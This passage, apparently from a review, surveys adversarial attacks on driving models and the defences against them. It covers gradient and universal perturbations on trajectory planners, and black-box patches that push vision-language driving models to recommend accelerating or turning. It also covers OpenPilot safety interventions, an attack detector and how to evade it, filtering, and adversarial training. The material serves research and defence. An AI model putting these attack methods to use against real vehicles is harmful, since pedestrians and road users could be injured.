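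A smaller budget produced much of the effect. On a smaller set of scenes, GTRS-Aug's collision rate rose from 11.4 per cent to 30.4 per cent with a budget of 2, the budget UniAda used on CILRS. It reached 50.6 per cent with a budget of 8 and 54.4 per cent with 32.

### Which term caused the collisions?

The researchers removed one term at a time to measure its contribution. Each cell gives the collision rate and the off-road rate. The percentages are consistent with a set of about 79 scenes, so each scene accounts for about 1.3 percentage points.

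| Loss | DiffusionDrive | GTRS-DP | GTRS-Aug | GTRS-Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 63% / 41% | 66% / 82% | 61% / 29% | 49% / 5% |
| Without forward | 41% / 38% | 53% / 53% | 44% / 33% | 18% / 14% |
| Without sideways | 47% / 4% | 59% / 32% | 59% / 15% | 43% / 4% |
| Without braking | 64% / 37% | 71% / 77% | 56% / 28% | 57% / 4% |

Removing the forward term reduced collisions the most on every planner. Removing the sideways term usually had the larger effect on road departures. On GTRS-Dense, though, removing the forward term caused more plans to leave the road, probably because that term holds the path straight.

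The braking term contributed little. Removing it increased collisions on three of the four planners, and the overall score was equal or lower on three. These results don't support keeping the term, although *Off the Rails* concludes that the full loss causes the most comprehensive damage. DERAIL works mainly by pushing the path forward and sideways, much as UniAda pushes towards "faster" and "right".

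NAVSIM may also understate the danger of braking, since it counts only collisions that are the tested car's fault. If that car stops without reason and another vehicle hits it from behind, the benchmark may not count the collision.

### Does the loss point towards collisions?

The researchers also built a separate loss for collisions and compared its gradient with DERAIL's. The average cosine similarity was 0.35 on one drive and 0.50 on another. For DP-Attacker, which maximises the planner's training loss, the averages were −0.02 and −0.07, so its gradient was nearly unrelated to the collision gradient.

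A cosine of 0.35 means that, for small perturbations of a given length, following DERAIL's gradient raises the collision loss 35 per cent as fast as following the collision loss's own gradient. This helps explain why DERAIL beats DP-Attacker with the same budget. It also suggests that attacking the collision loss directly could be stronger, but *Off the Rails* reports no such attack.

For controllability, the cosine between the gradients of planned direction and planned speed would matter more, but the study doesn't report it.

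### One pattern for many frames

DERAIL needs one to two seconds to compute a perturbation, too long for an attacker who must alter every frame of a live camera feed. The researchers therefore also tested universal patches and universal perturbations of the whole front image. They pasted each patch digitally onto the nearest vehicle 5 to 10 metres away, at half that vehicle's height and width in the image. The table shows collision rates, with a separate clean rate for each test because the two used different scenes.

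| Planner | Whole image: clean / new for each frame / universal | Patch: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.9% / 44.3% / 34.7% | 1.3% / 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 14.7% / 54.1% / 44.7% | 9.3% / 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 13.8% / 44.6% / 36.0% | 2.6% / 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 11.1% / 37.3% / 15.2% | 0.7% / 2.9% |

Universal perturbations of the whole image remained strong on three planners but added only 4 points on GTRS-Dense. On GTRS-DP, the universal pattern lowered the score slightly more than the patterns made for individual frames, so the frame-by-frame search must have missed better patterns, as did the frame-by-frame attacks that UniAda outperformed.

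The patches were much weaker, adding only 1.4 percentage points to GTRS-DP's collision rate. The researchers trained a patch for each drive and tested it on scenes from the same drive, so a patch might do even worse on an unfamiliar road. In a test on one drive, two planners' collision rates at least doubled, to 33 per cent, but the percentages are consistent with a set of only 12 scenes, in which 33 per cent would be four collisions.

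Off-road rates stayed at about 2 per cent or less with the patches, so the patches mainly caused collisions, probably by changing the vehicle's speed. This doesn't rule out a patch that changes a planner's direction, because these patches were on other vehicles and *Off the Rails* describes the patch as collision-focused.

Attackers also benefit from knowing which planner they are targeting. A universal pattern computed on GTRS-DP lowered GTRS-Dense's score from 0.86 to 0.78, but patterns computed on DiffusionDrive had almost no effect on the GTRS planners, and vice versa.

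### Is this a closed-loop result?

NAVSIM is an open-loop test with a check for collisions. The planner receives one recorded frame and makes one plan, and the car's movement never produces a new image. *Off the Rails* describes the scoring as closed-loop because a simulated controller drives a simple model of the car along the planned path. Wang and colleagues' results on UniAD are also open-loop.

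A collision rate of 38 per cent therefore means that 38 per cent of the plans would cause a collision if the car followed them. A real planner replaces its plan many times before the car reaches the end of it. With the wider spacing in the first table, the car would be only 1 metre too far forward after half a second, and a clean plan could still correct the error. But if the attack works on every frame, the errors could build up. Of the attacks on waypoint models covered here, only Wong and colleagues' patches were tested in closed loop.

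### Driving models that answer in words

Some newer driving models combine a camera with a language model and describe what the car should do. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, attacked three of them, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in the CARLA simulator. The attacker chooses a target sentence, and the loss measures how far the model's answer is from it in meaning:

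L = 1 − cosine similarity(answer, target)

A separate text network turns both sentences into lists of numbers so they can be compared. The attacker doesn't need the driving model's weights. The search tries small random changes to the patch and records which ones bring the answer closer to the target. It uses about 6,000 queries per patch.

In one scenario, a car approaches a pedestrian on a crossing at 30 km/h, and a patch on a bus shelter is meant to make the model recommend accelerating. In the other, a car travels at 85 km/h beside a concrete barrier, and a patch on a billboard is meant to make the model recommend turning right. The table shows how often the models recommended the target action.

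| Model | "Accelerate" at the crossing | "Turn right" on the highway |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 73.1% | 79.2% |
| OmniDrive | 71.8% | 75.6% |
| LeapVAD | 68.4% | 81.7% |

Without a patch, the models recommended an unsafe action on 3.8 to 6.3 per cent of frames. The attack sometimes worked without hiding the danger. Under attack, LeapVAD still mentioned the pedestrian on 48.2 per cent of frames. If this rate and the rate at which it recommended accelerating cover the same frames, it mentioned the pedestrian but recommended accelerating on at least 17 per cent of them.

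Fernandez and colleagues also measured persistence, which UniAda's results don't include. The longest unbroken run of successes averaged 6.2 to 7.8 frames, sampled every half second. The upper figure is doubtful because the billboard becomes visible at about 80 metres, and the car covers that distance in 3.4 seconds, enough time for only seven frames.

The study scores only the recommended actions, so although it calls its experiments closed-loop, it doesn't show that a car accelerated or turned. The two targets also belong to separate scenarios, so the results can't show whether one patch could produce "turn right and accelerate". Even a perfect attack of this kind would set only the direction of a change, because "accelerate" doesn't specify how much.

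These patches transferred between models much better than DERAIL's patterns. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025), patches computed for one of the three models succeeded on 58 to 74 per cent of attempts against another, compared with 72 to 86 per cent against the one they were computed for. A word such as "accelerate" covers many different answers, so it may be an easier target than a particular path.

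In *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025) tried to make general-purpose models report a stop sign that wasn't there, which could lead to an unwanted stop. Their patch covered about 1 per cent of the image and changed each pixel by at most 16 levels. It succeeded on 40.3 per cent of images with GPT-4o and 14.5 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4, both now old models. The question in the main test was what was most likely to affect the next driving decision, so a success is a wrong description of the road, which is less directly tied to the car's controls than a wrong recommendation.

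### Can a collision rate replace steering and speed errors?

A collision rate measures danger better than an average steering or speed error. It requires no threshold in degrees, conversion to km/h or judgement about how steering and speed errors compare, and it excludes harmless deviations. But it depends on the traffic in the recording, so the same altered path counts as a collision only when a car is in the way.

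Collision rate can't replace separate errors for speed and direction as a measure of the attacker's control. An attack that makes the planner accelerate into the car ahead can produce the same collision rate as one that makes it swerve into the next lane, although the first controls speed and the second controls direction. Off-road rate helps a little, but a car can leave the road because it turned too far or because it entered a bend too fast.

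Researchers could recover the missing information without a new attack. Each attacked plan already contains a direction and a speed, so they could report how much each differs from the clean plan and how often both change together. They could also divide the path error into a part along the road and a part across it.

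## What protects a car against combined steering and speed errors?

None of the defences described here reliably protects a car against both errors at once. Emergency braking with its own sensor can prevent forward collisions, but it often leaves a steering error uncorrected. In simulations with both errors, a simulated driver with no automatic help prevented 69 per cent of accidents, the best result. Attack detectors and adversarial training could address both errors, because they work on the image or the model rather than on one command, but the evidence for them is weaker.

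| Defence | Steering error | Speed error | Assumption | Test against an attacker who knows of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Only if it happens to stop the car in time | Catches missing or late braking, but not needless stops | Its sensor is not under attack | No |
| Limits on acceleration and braking | No effect | Limits its size | Someone or something takes over in time | No |
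| Human driver | Can correct it | Can correct it | The driver notices and reacts quickly | No |
| Attack detector | Can flag it | Can flag it | The attack resembles the training examples, and the car has a safe response | No |
| Image filtering | Reduced it on one of four planners | Reduced it on one of four planners | The filter removes the perturbation | No |
| Adversarial training | Not measured separately | Not measured separately | Training attacks resemble real ones | Yes |

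### Errors injected into OpenPilot

In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues tested how well common safety features protect a car once an attack has fooled OpenPilot's network. They altered the network's predictions by amounts taken from earlier patch attacks instead of running patches themselves, so their results don't show how often an attack succeeds.

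The distance error added 10 metres to the predicted distance to the vehicle ahead when that vehicle was within 80 metres, 15 metres when it was within 25, and 38 metres when it was within 20. The curvature error changed the planned curve by 3 per cent while the car drove over an imaginary patch on the road. The researchers equate this with a steering change of up to 10°. A third type of attack combined both errors.

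The simulated car approached a slower vehicle at 50 miles per hour (22 metres per second), starting 60 or 230 metres behind it. In four of the six scenarios, the vehicle ahead kept a steady speed, sped up, slowed down or braked to a stop. In the other two, another car cut in or the nearer of two vehicles ahead changed lanes. Ten repeats of each combination of scenario and starting distance gave 120 drives per type of error.

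The simulated driver reacted after 2.5 seconds. The driver braked in response to a collision warning, unexpected acceleration or an unsafe gap, and steered back when the car came too close to a lane line. OpenPilot's usual limits capped commanded acceleration at 2 m/s² and braking at 3.5 m/s². Emergency braking was either off, based on the altered distance, or based on an independent sensor.

Without any of these interventions, every drive with an injected error ended in an accident. OpenPilot also had accidents in 12 of 120 drives without an attack, and ten of those accidents happened when the vehicle ahead braked to a stop. The table shows the share of accidents that each combination prevented.

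| Active interventions | Distance error | Curvature error | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| Driver and limits | 45.0% | 45.8% | 38.3% |
| Emergency braking, altered data | 19.2% | 40.0% | 25.8% |
| Emergency braking, own sensor | 100% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| Driver, limits and emergency braking, altered data | 50.8% | 47.3% | 50.0% |
| Driver, limits and emergency braking, own sensor | 100% | 53.3% | 51.7% |

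Emergency braking depends on the time to collision, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. At 50 miles per hour, the system starts braking when this time falls below 5.9 seconds and brakes fully below 2.3 seconds. If a car travelling at 30 miles per hour cuts in 20 metres ahead, the true time to collision is 2.2 seconds, so the system should brake fully. With the injected error, the distance seems to be 58 metres and the time 6.5 seconds, so the system doesn't brake.

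The 100 per cent result for an independent sensor may not hold elsewhere. The cruise control attack described earlier still succeeded in almost half of its runs when emergency braking had its own camera.

When both errors occurred, emergency braking with its own sensor prevented every forward collision, but 58 per cent of drives still ended with the car leaving its lane or hitting a vehicle beside it. Emergency braking also prevented some accidents from the curvature error alone, because the car was accelerating towards the vehicle ahead and the braking stopped it before it left the lane. On an empty road, emergency braking would not activate.

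A speed error can also cause a lane departure. Without interventions, 17.5 per cent of the drives with only a distance error ended in a sideways accident, because the car took a bend too fast or changed lanes to avoid a vehicle that had cut in.

The researchers also tried a machine-learning backup that took over when its commands differed too much from OpenPilot's. Although it received correct sensor data, it prevented only 23 per cent of accidents when both errors were present. When only the distance error was present, it prevented nearly all forward collisions, but 66 per cent of drives ended in a sideways accident instead.

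### Interventions that conflict

When steering and speed were both wrong, the driver alone prevented 69 per cent of accidents, but adding limits and emergency braking lowered this to 50 to 52 per cent. Chen, Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to emergency braking, which has the highest priority and overrides the driver.

Their results suggest another cause. With only the driver and the limits, the rate had already fallen to 38 per cent, and adding emergency braking raised it again. The driver intervened about as often with the limits as without them, but with the limits, sideways accidents rose from 22.5 to 54.2 per cent of drives. Perhaps the limits also weakened the driver's braking, although the limits' low priority should have prevented this. The researchers didn't test the limits alone, so the cause remains unclear.

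It is also surprising that the driver prevented more accidents with both errors than with either one alone. Braking may be part of the reason, because a slower car drifts out of its lane less quickly, and the driver braked in 64 per cent of drives with both errors, compared with 30 per cent with only the curvature error. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the driver braked as often with only the distance error as with both, yet prevented fewer accidents.

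A driver's quick reactions helped more against steering errors than against distance errors. When the reaction time rose from 1 to 3.5 seconds, the driver's success rate fell from 77.5 to 40 per cent for the curvature error, but only from 53 to 42 per cent for the distance error. Steering errors were also harder to correct on an icy road. When the driver was combined with limits and emergency braking that relied on altered data, reducing the road's friction by 75 per cent cut the success rate for the curvature error from 47 to 18 per cent.

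None of these tests involved an attacker who adapts to the defences. Such an attacker could wait for an empty road, where emergency braking can't help, and then attack only the steering.

### What limits on acceleration leave open

If a car should hold its speed but accelerates at 2 m/s² for the driver's 2.5-second reaction time, its extra speed and extra distance are

2 × 2.5 = 5 m/s

½ × 2 × 2.5² = 6.25 m

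The limit therefore caps the extra speed at 18 km/h and the extra distance at about one and a half car lengths. This could prevent a collision if the car keeps a normal following distance.

The effect is larger if the car should be braking. Compared with a car braking at 3.5 m/s², a car accelerating at 2 m/s² is 13.75 m/s faster after 2.5 seconds and has travelled 17 metres further. The limit allows this because it checks only the size of the command, not whether the car should accelerate or brake.

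A car can also stop needlessly without exceeding the limits. Braking at 3.5 m/s², a car travelling at 50 miles per hour stops in 6.4 seconds. If the driver behind takes 2.5 seconds to react, the gap shrinks by 11 metres before that driver brakes. A stricter braking limit would reduce the danger of a rear-end collision but make necessary stops longer.

Limits on acceleration and braking don't affect steering, and a similar limit on steering would be of little use. In the simple car model used earlier, a car that follows a curve with a radius of 1.8 kilometres at 50 miles per hour drifts 0.85 metres in 2.5 seconds, enough to reach the lane line. Its front wheels turn by less than 0.1° to do this. A limit strict enough to prevent it would also stop the car from following any tighter bend. Checking the steering requires information about where the road goes, such as the GPS targets that overrode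 the steering patches in simulated agents.

### Detecting an altered image

A detector checks the camera images for signs of an attack, regardless of whether the attack changes steering or speed. To develop the detector in *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) first attacked two driving agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator. Both agents combine cameras with LiDAR, but the attacks targeted only the camera images.

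The researchers simulated three attacks that need no access to the agent. One blurs the image, as sound waves can when they disturb a camera's stabiliser. Another adds faint patterns, with a perturbation budget of 4 or 8, that make object detectors report objects that aren't there. The third adds coloured strips, as electromagnetic interference can. All three are meant to disrupt the driving rather than produce a particular command.

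LiDAR didn't make the driving agents Transfuser and Interfuser safe when their cameras were under attack. Each agent drove one 1,130-metre route in dense traffic. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every collision or other infraction. Blurring every camera frame reduced Transfuser's score from 100 to 0.13 and Interfuser's from 74 to 1.5. Blurring every eleventh frame, about twice a second, still reduced Transfuser's score to 36.

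The results for the other attacks are erratic. For example, Transfuser scored 1.1 with the smaller pattern budget on every fourth frame, but 21.6 with the larger one. Interfuser sometimes scored higher under attack than without one. The published scores appear to come from single drives, and one collision with a vehicle reduces a perfect score to 60, so small differences mean little.

The faint patterns probably caused crashes more through speed than through steering. With a budget of 8 on every frame, Transfuser had five collisions, but its average distance from the lane centre rose only from 0.23 metres without an attack to 0.26 metres. Late braking would fit this result. Blurring every frame also caused large steering errors, and Interfuser strayed more than 5 metres from the lane centre on average. These are inferences from the car's path, because the published results don't include separate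 steering and speed errors.

The AD² detector compares the current and previous images from three cameras with overlapping views. A small image network reduces each image to 64 numbers. One transformer block then checks for inconsistencies between the cameras, and another for those between the current and previous images. The detector labels the current images as normal or as one of the three attacks.

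The AD² detector made no mistakes on 4,450 test samples from a different route. The best competing detector was 98 per cent accurate and had about 20 times as many parameters as AD², which has 1.1 million. On a graphics card, AD² makes each decision in 0.16 milliseconds, well within the 50 milliseconds between frames.

This perfect score applies only to attacks that were in the training data. Sahu and colleagues also tried flagging unusual images as attacks, without training on examples of attacks. That method found the blurred images but missed all the faint patterns, so a detector might also miss a new kind of faint attack that it wasn't trained to recognise.

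The test is also too small to rule out frequent false alarms. Even if the samples were independent, zero false alarms in 1,780 normal samples would be compatible with a true rate of about 0.17 per cent, or about 120 false alarms an hour at 20 frames per second.

The researchers suggest that an alarm from the detector could trigger a safe stop or a backup controller, but they didn't build either. If alarms stopped the car, attackers could set off the detector on purpose to make the car stop where it shouldn't.

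They also assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector, and argue that evading it with sound or radio waves would require very precise signals. This argument doesn't apply to digital attacks such as UniAda, in which the attacker controls every pixel. An attacker with the detector's weights could add a third term to the joint loss that rewards images the detector labels as normal.

### Filtering the image

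A simpler defence is meant to destroy the perturbation by changing every image slightly before it reaches the model. *Off the Rails* tested smoothing, random noise and random colour changes against DERAIL, its attack on trajectory planners.

Smoothing helped DiffusionDrive most, cutting its collision rate under attack from 44 to 27 per cent and its off-road rate from 26 to 8 per cent. The larger relative drop in road departures suggests that smoothing may have protected direction better than speed, although either error can cause a collision. The filters had little effect on the three GTRS planners, and GTRS-Dense's collision rate rose from 37 to 41 per cent with added noise.

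The attacker in these tests didn't take the filters into account. An attack computed with the filters included might work better, so even the improvement on DiffusionDrive may overstate how much they protect a car.

*Off the Rails* also suggests, but doesn't test, a fixed check on the geometry and motion of the chosen path. This could reject an impossibly sharp turn or an abrupt jump in speed, but a smooth path into the car ahead would pass unless the check also used that car's position.

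### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training teaches a model to give correct outputs on attacked images. At each training step, an attack finds a perturbation that increases the model's error, and training then changes the model's weights to reduce that error. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies a version of this called MA²T to UniAD and another planner, VAD.

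MA²T adds noise to the images and between the modules, much like the module-wise attack on UniAD described earlier. The training then gives more weight to modules whose losses have recently fallen less than the others, much as UniAda does for steering and acceleration. These weights hardly changed. On UniAD, the planning weight went from 1 to 1.023 and the map weight from 1 to 0.981.

The table shows UniAD's average path error over the next three seconds on recorded drives. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks.

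| Training | No attack | FGSM | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.08 m | 2.18 m | 2.55 m |
| Adversarial, with FGSM | 1.43 m | 1.41 m | 2.15 m |
| MA²T | 1.28 m | 1.62 m | 1.78 m |

MA²T removed about half of the extra error that AutoAttack caused, but made normal planning 19 per cent less accurate. Training with FGSM worked better against FGSM and worse against AutoAttack, so the protection depends on the attack used in training. MA²T also added three passes through the training data to UniAD's normal training, and each pass took a day.

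The results for VAD are less convincing. The paper's text reports a 0.58-metre reduction in path error, but its table shows a reduction of at most 0.11 metres compared with normal training. According to the same table, the protected model planned better under two of the attacks than on clean images, which casts doubt on the figures.

MA²T is the only defence here that its developers tested against attacks tailored to it. The strongest of these attacks added noise throughout UniAD to damage the final plan. MA²T reduced the resulting path error by 3.49 metres, or 58 per cent, to about 2.5 metres. The attack used only five gradient steps, and more steps might do more damage.

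The researchers also ran a closed-loop test in CARLA with a universal perturbation, the same type of attack as UniAda.

| Model and condition | Driving score | Overtaking success | Emergency braking success |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, no attack | 39.4 | 12.5% | 14.5% |
| UniAD, attacked | 37.9 | 6.7% | 7.3% |
| UniAD with MA²T, attacked | 38.9 | 10.3% | 27.4% |
| VAD, no attack | 37.7 | 17.5% | 14.5% |
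| VAD, attacked | 25.6 | 0% | 0% |
| VAD with MA²T, attacked | 35.4 | 16.7% | 11.8% |

Emergency braking depends mainly on speed, while overtaking requires both steering and speed. Performance on both improved with MA²T, but this is weak evidence that the training protected more than steering, because the models failed most of these manoeuvres even without an attack. The text gives VAD's score with MA²T as 26.9, not 35.4. If 26.9 is correct, the training restored almost none of the lost performance.

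Some adversarial training prepares driving models for dangerous traffic rather than altered images. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) reports that training on selected hostile scenarios led to a 26 per cent lower crash rate than ordinary adversarial training. *VILTA* (2026) creates such scenarios with a model that processes both images and text. Such training could help a car recover after an attack puts it in danger, but it doesn't directly teach the model to resist altered images.

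### Would training against steering attacks protect speed?

Nobody appears to have tested whether training a driving model against steering attacks alone also protects its acceleration output. In the three-pixel model from the first section, such training could leave the throttle just as vulnerable. Suppose it halves the three steering weights and leaves the throttle weights unchanged. With a budget of 2, the strongest steering attack then causes an error of 0.8° instead of 1.6°, but the strongest throttle attack still adds 1.2 percentage points. A joint attack shifts the steering by 0.6° instead of 1.2°, but still changes the throttle by 0.8 points.

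In a real network, whether training protects both steering and acceleration probably depends on which layers it changes. In CILRS, making the shared image features more stable could protect both, but training that mainly changes the final steering layers would leave acceleration vulnerable.

The MA²T experiments give some reason to expect the less favourable result. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that freezing UniAD's early modules during training left its performance about the same, but freezing the planning module made it clearly worse, so much of the protection seems to come from layers close to the output. They also found that noise aimed at all the modules' losses gave better protection than noise aimed only at the planning loss. This evidence is indirect because neither result concerns separate steering and acceleration outputs.

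*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a way to defend robots by adversarially training the visual encoder, which turns images into features. This might protect steering and speed together in a driving model that predicts both from shared features, but it would have to be tested on such a model.

A direct test would need three copies of CILRS, one trained against steering attacks, one against acceleration attacks and one against joint attacks. Researchers could then run all three attacks on each copy and record its steering and acceleration outputs. Comparing the copies with the original model on clean images would also show how much each type of training reduces normal driving accuracy.
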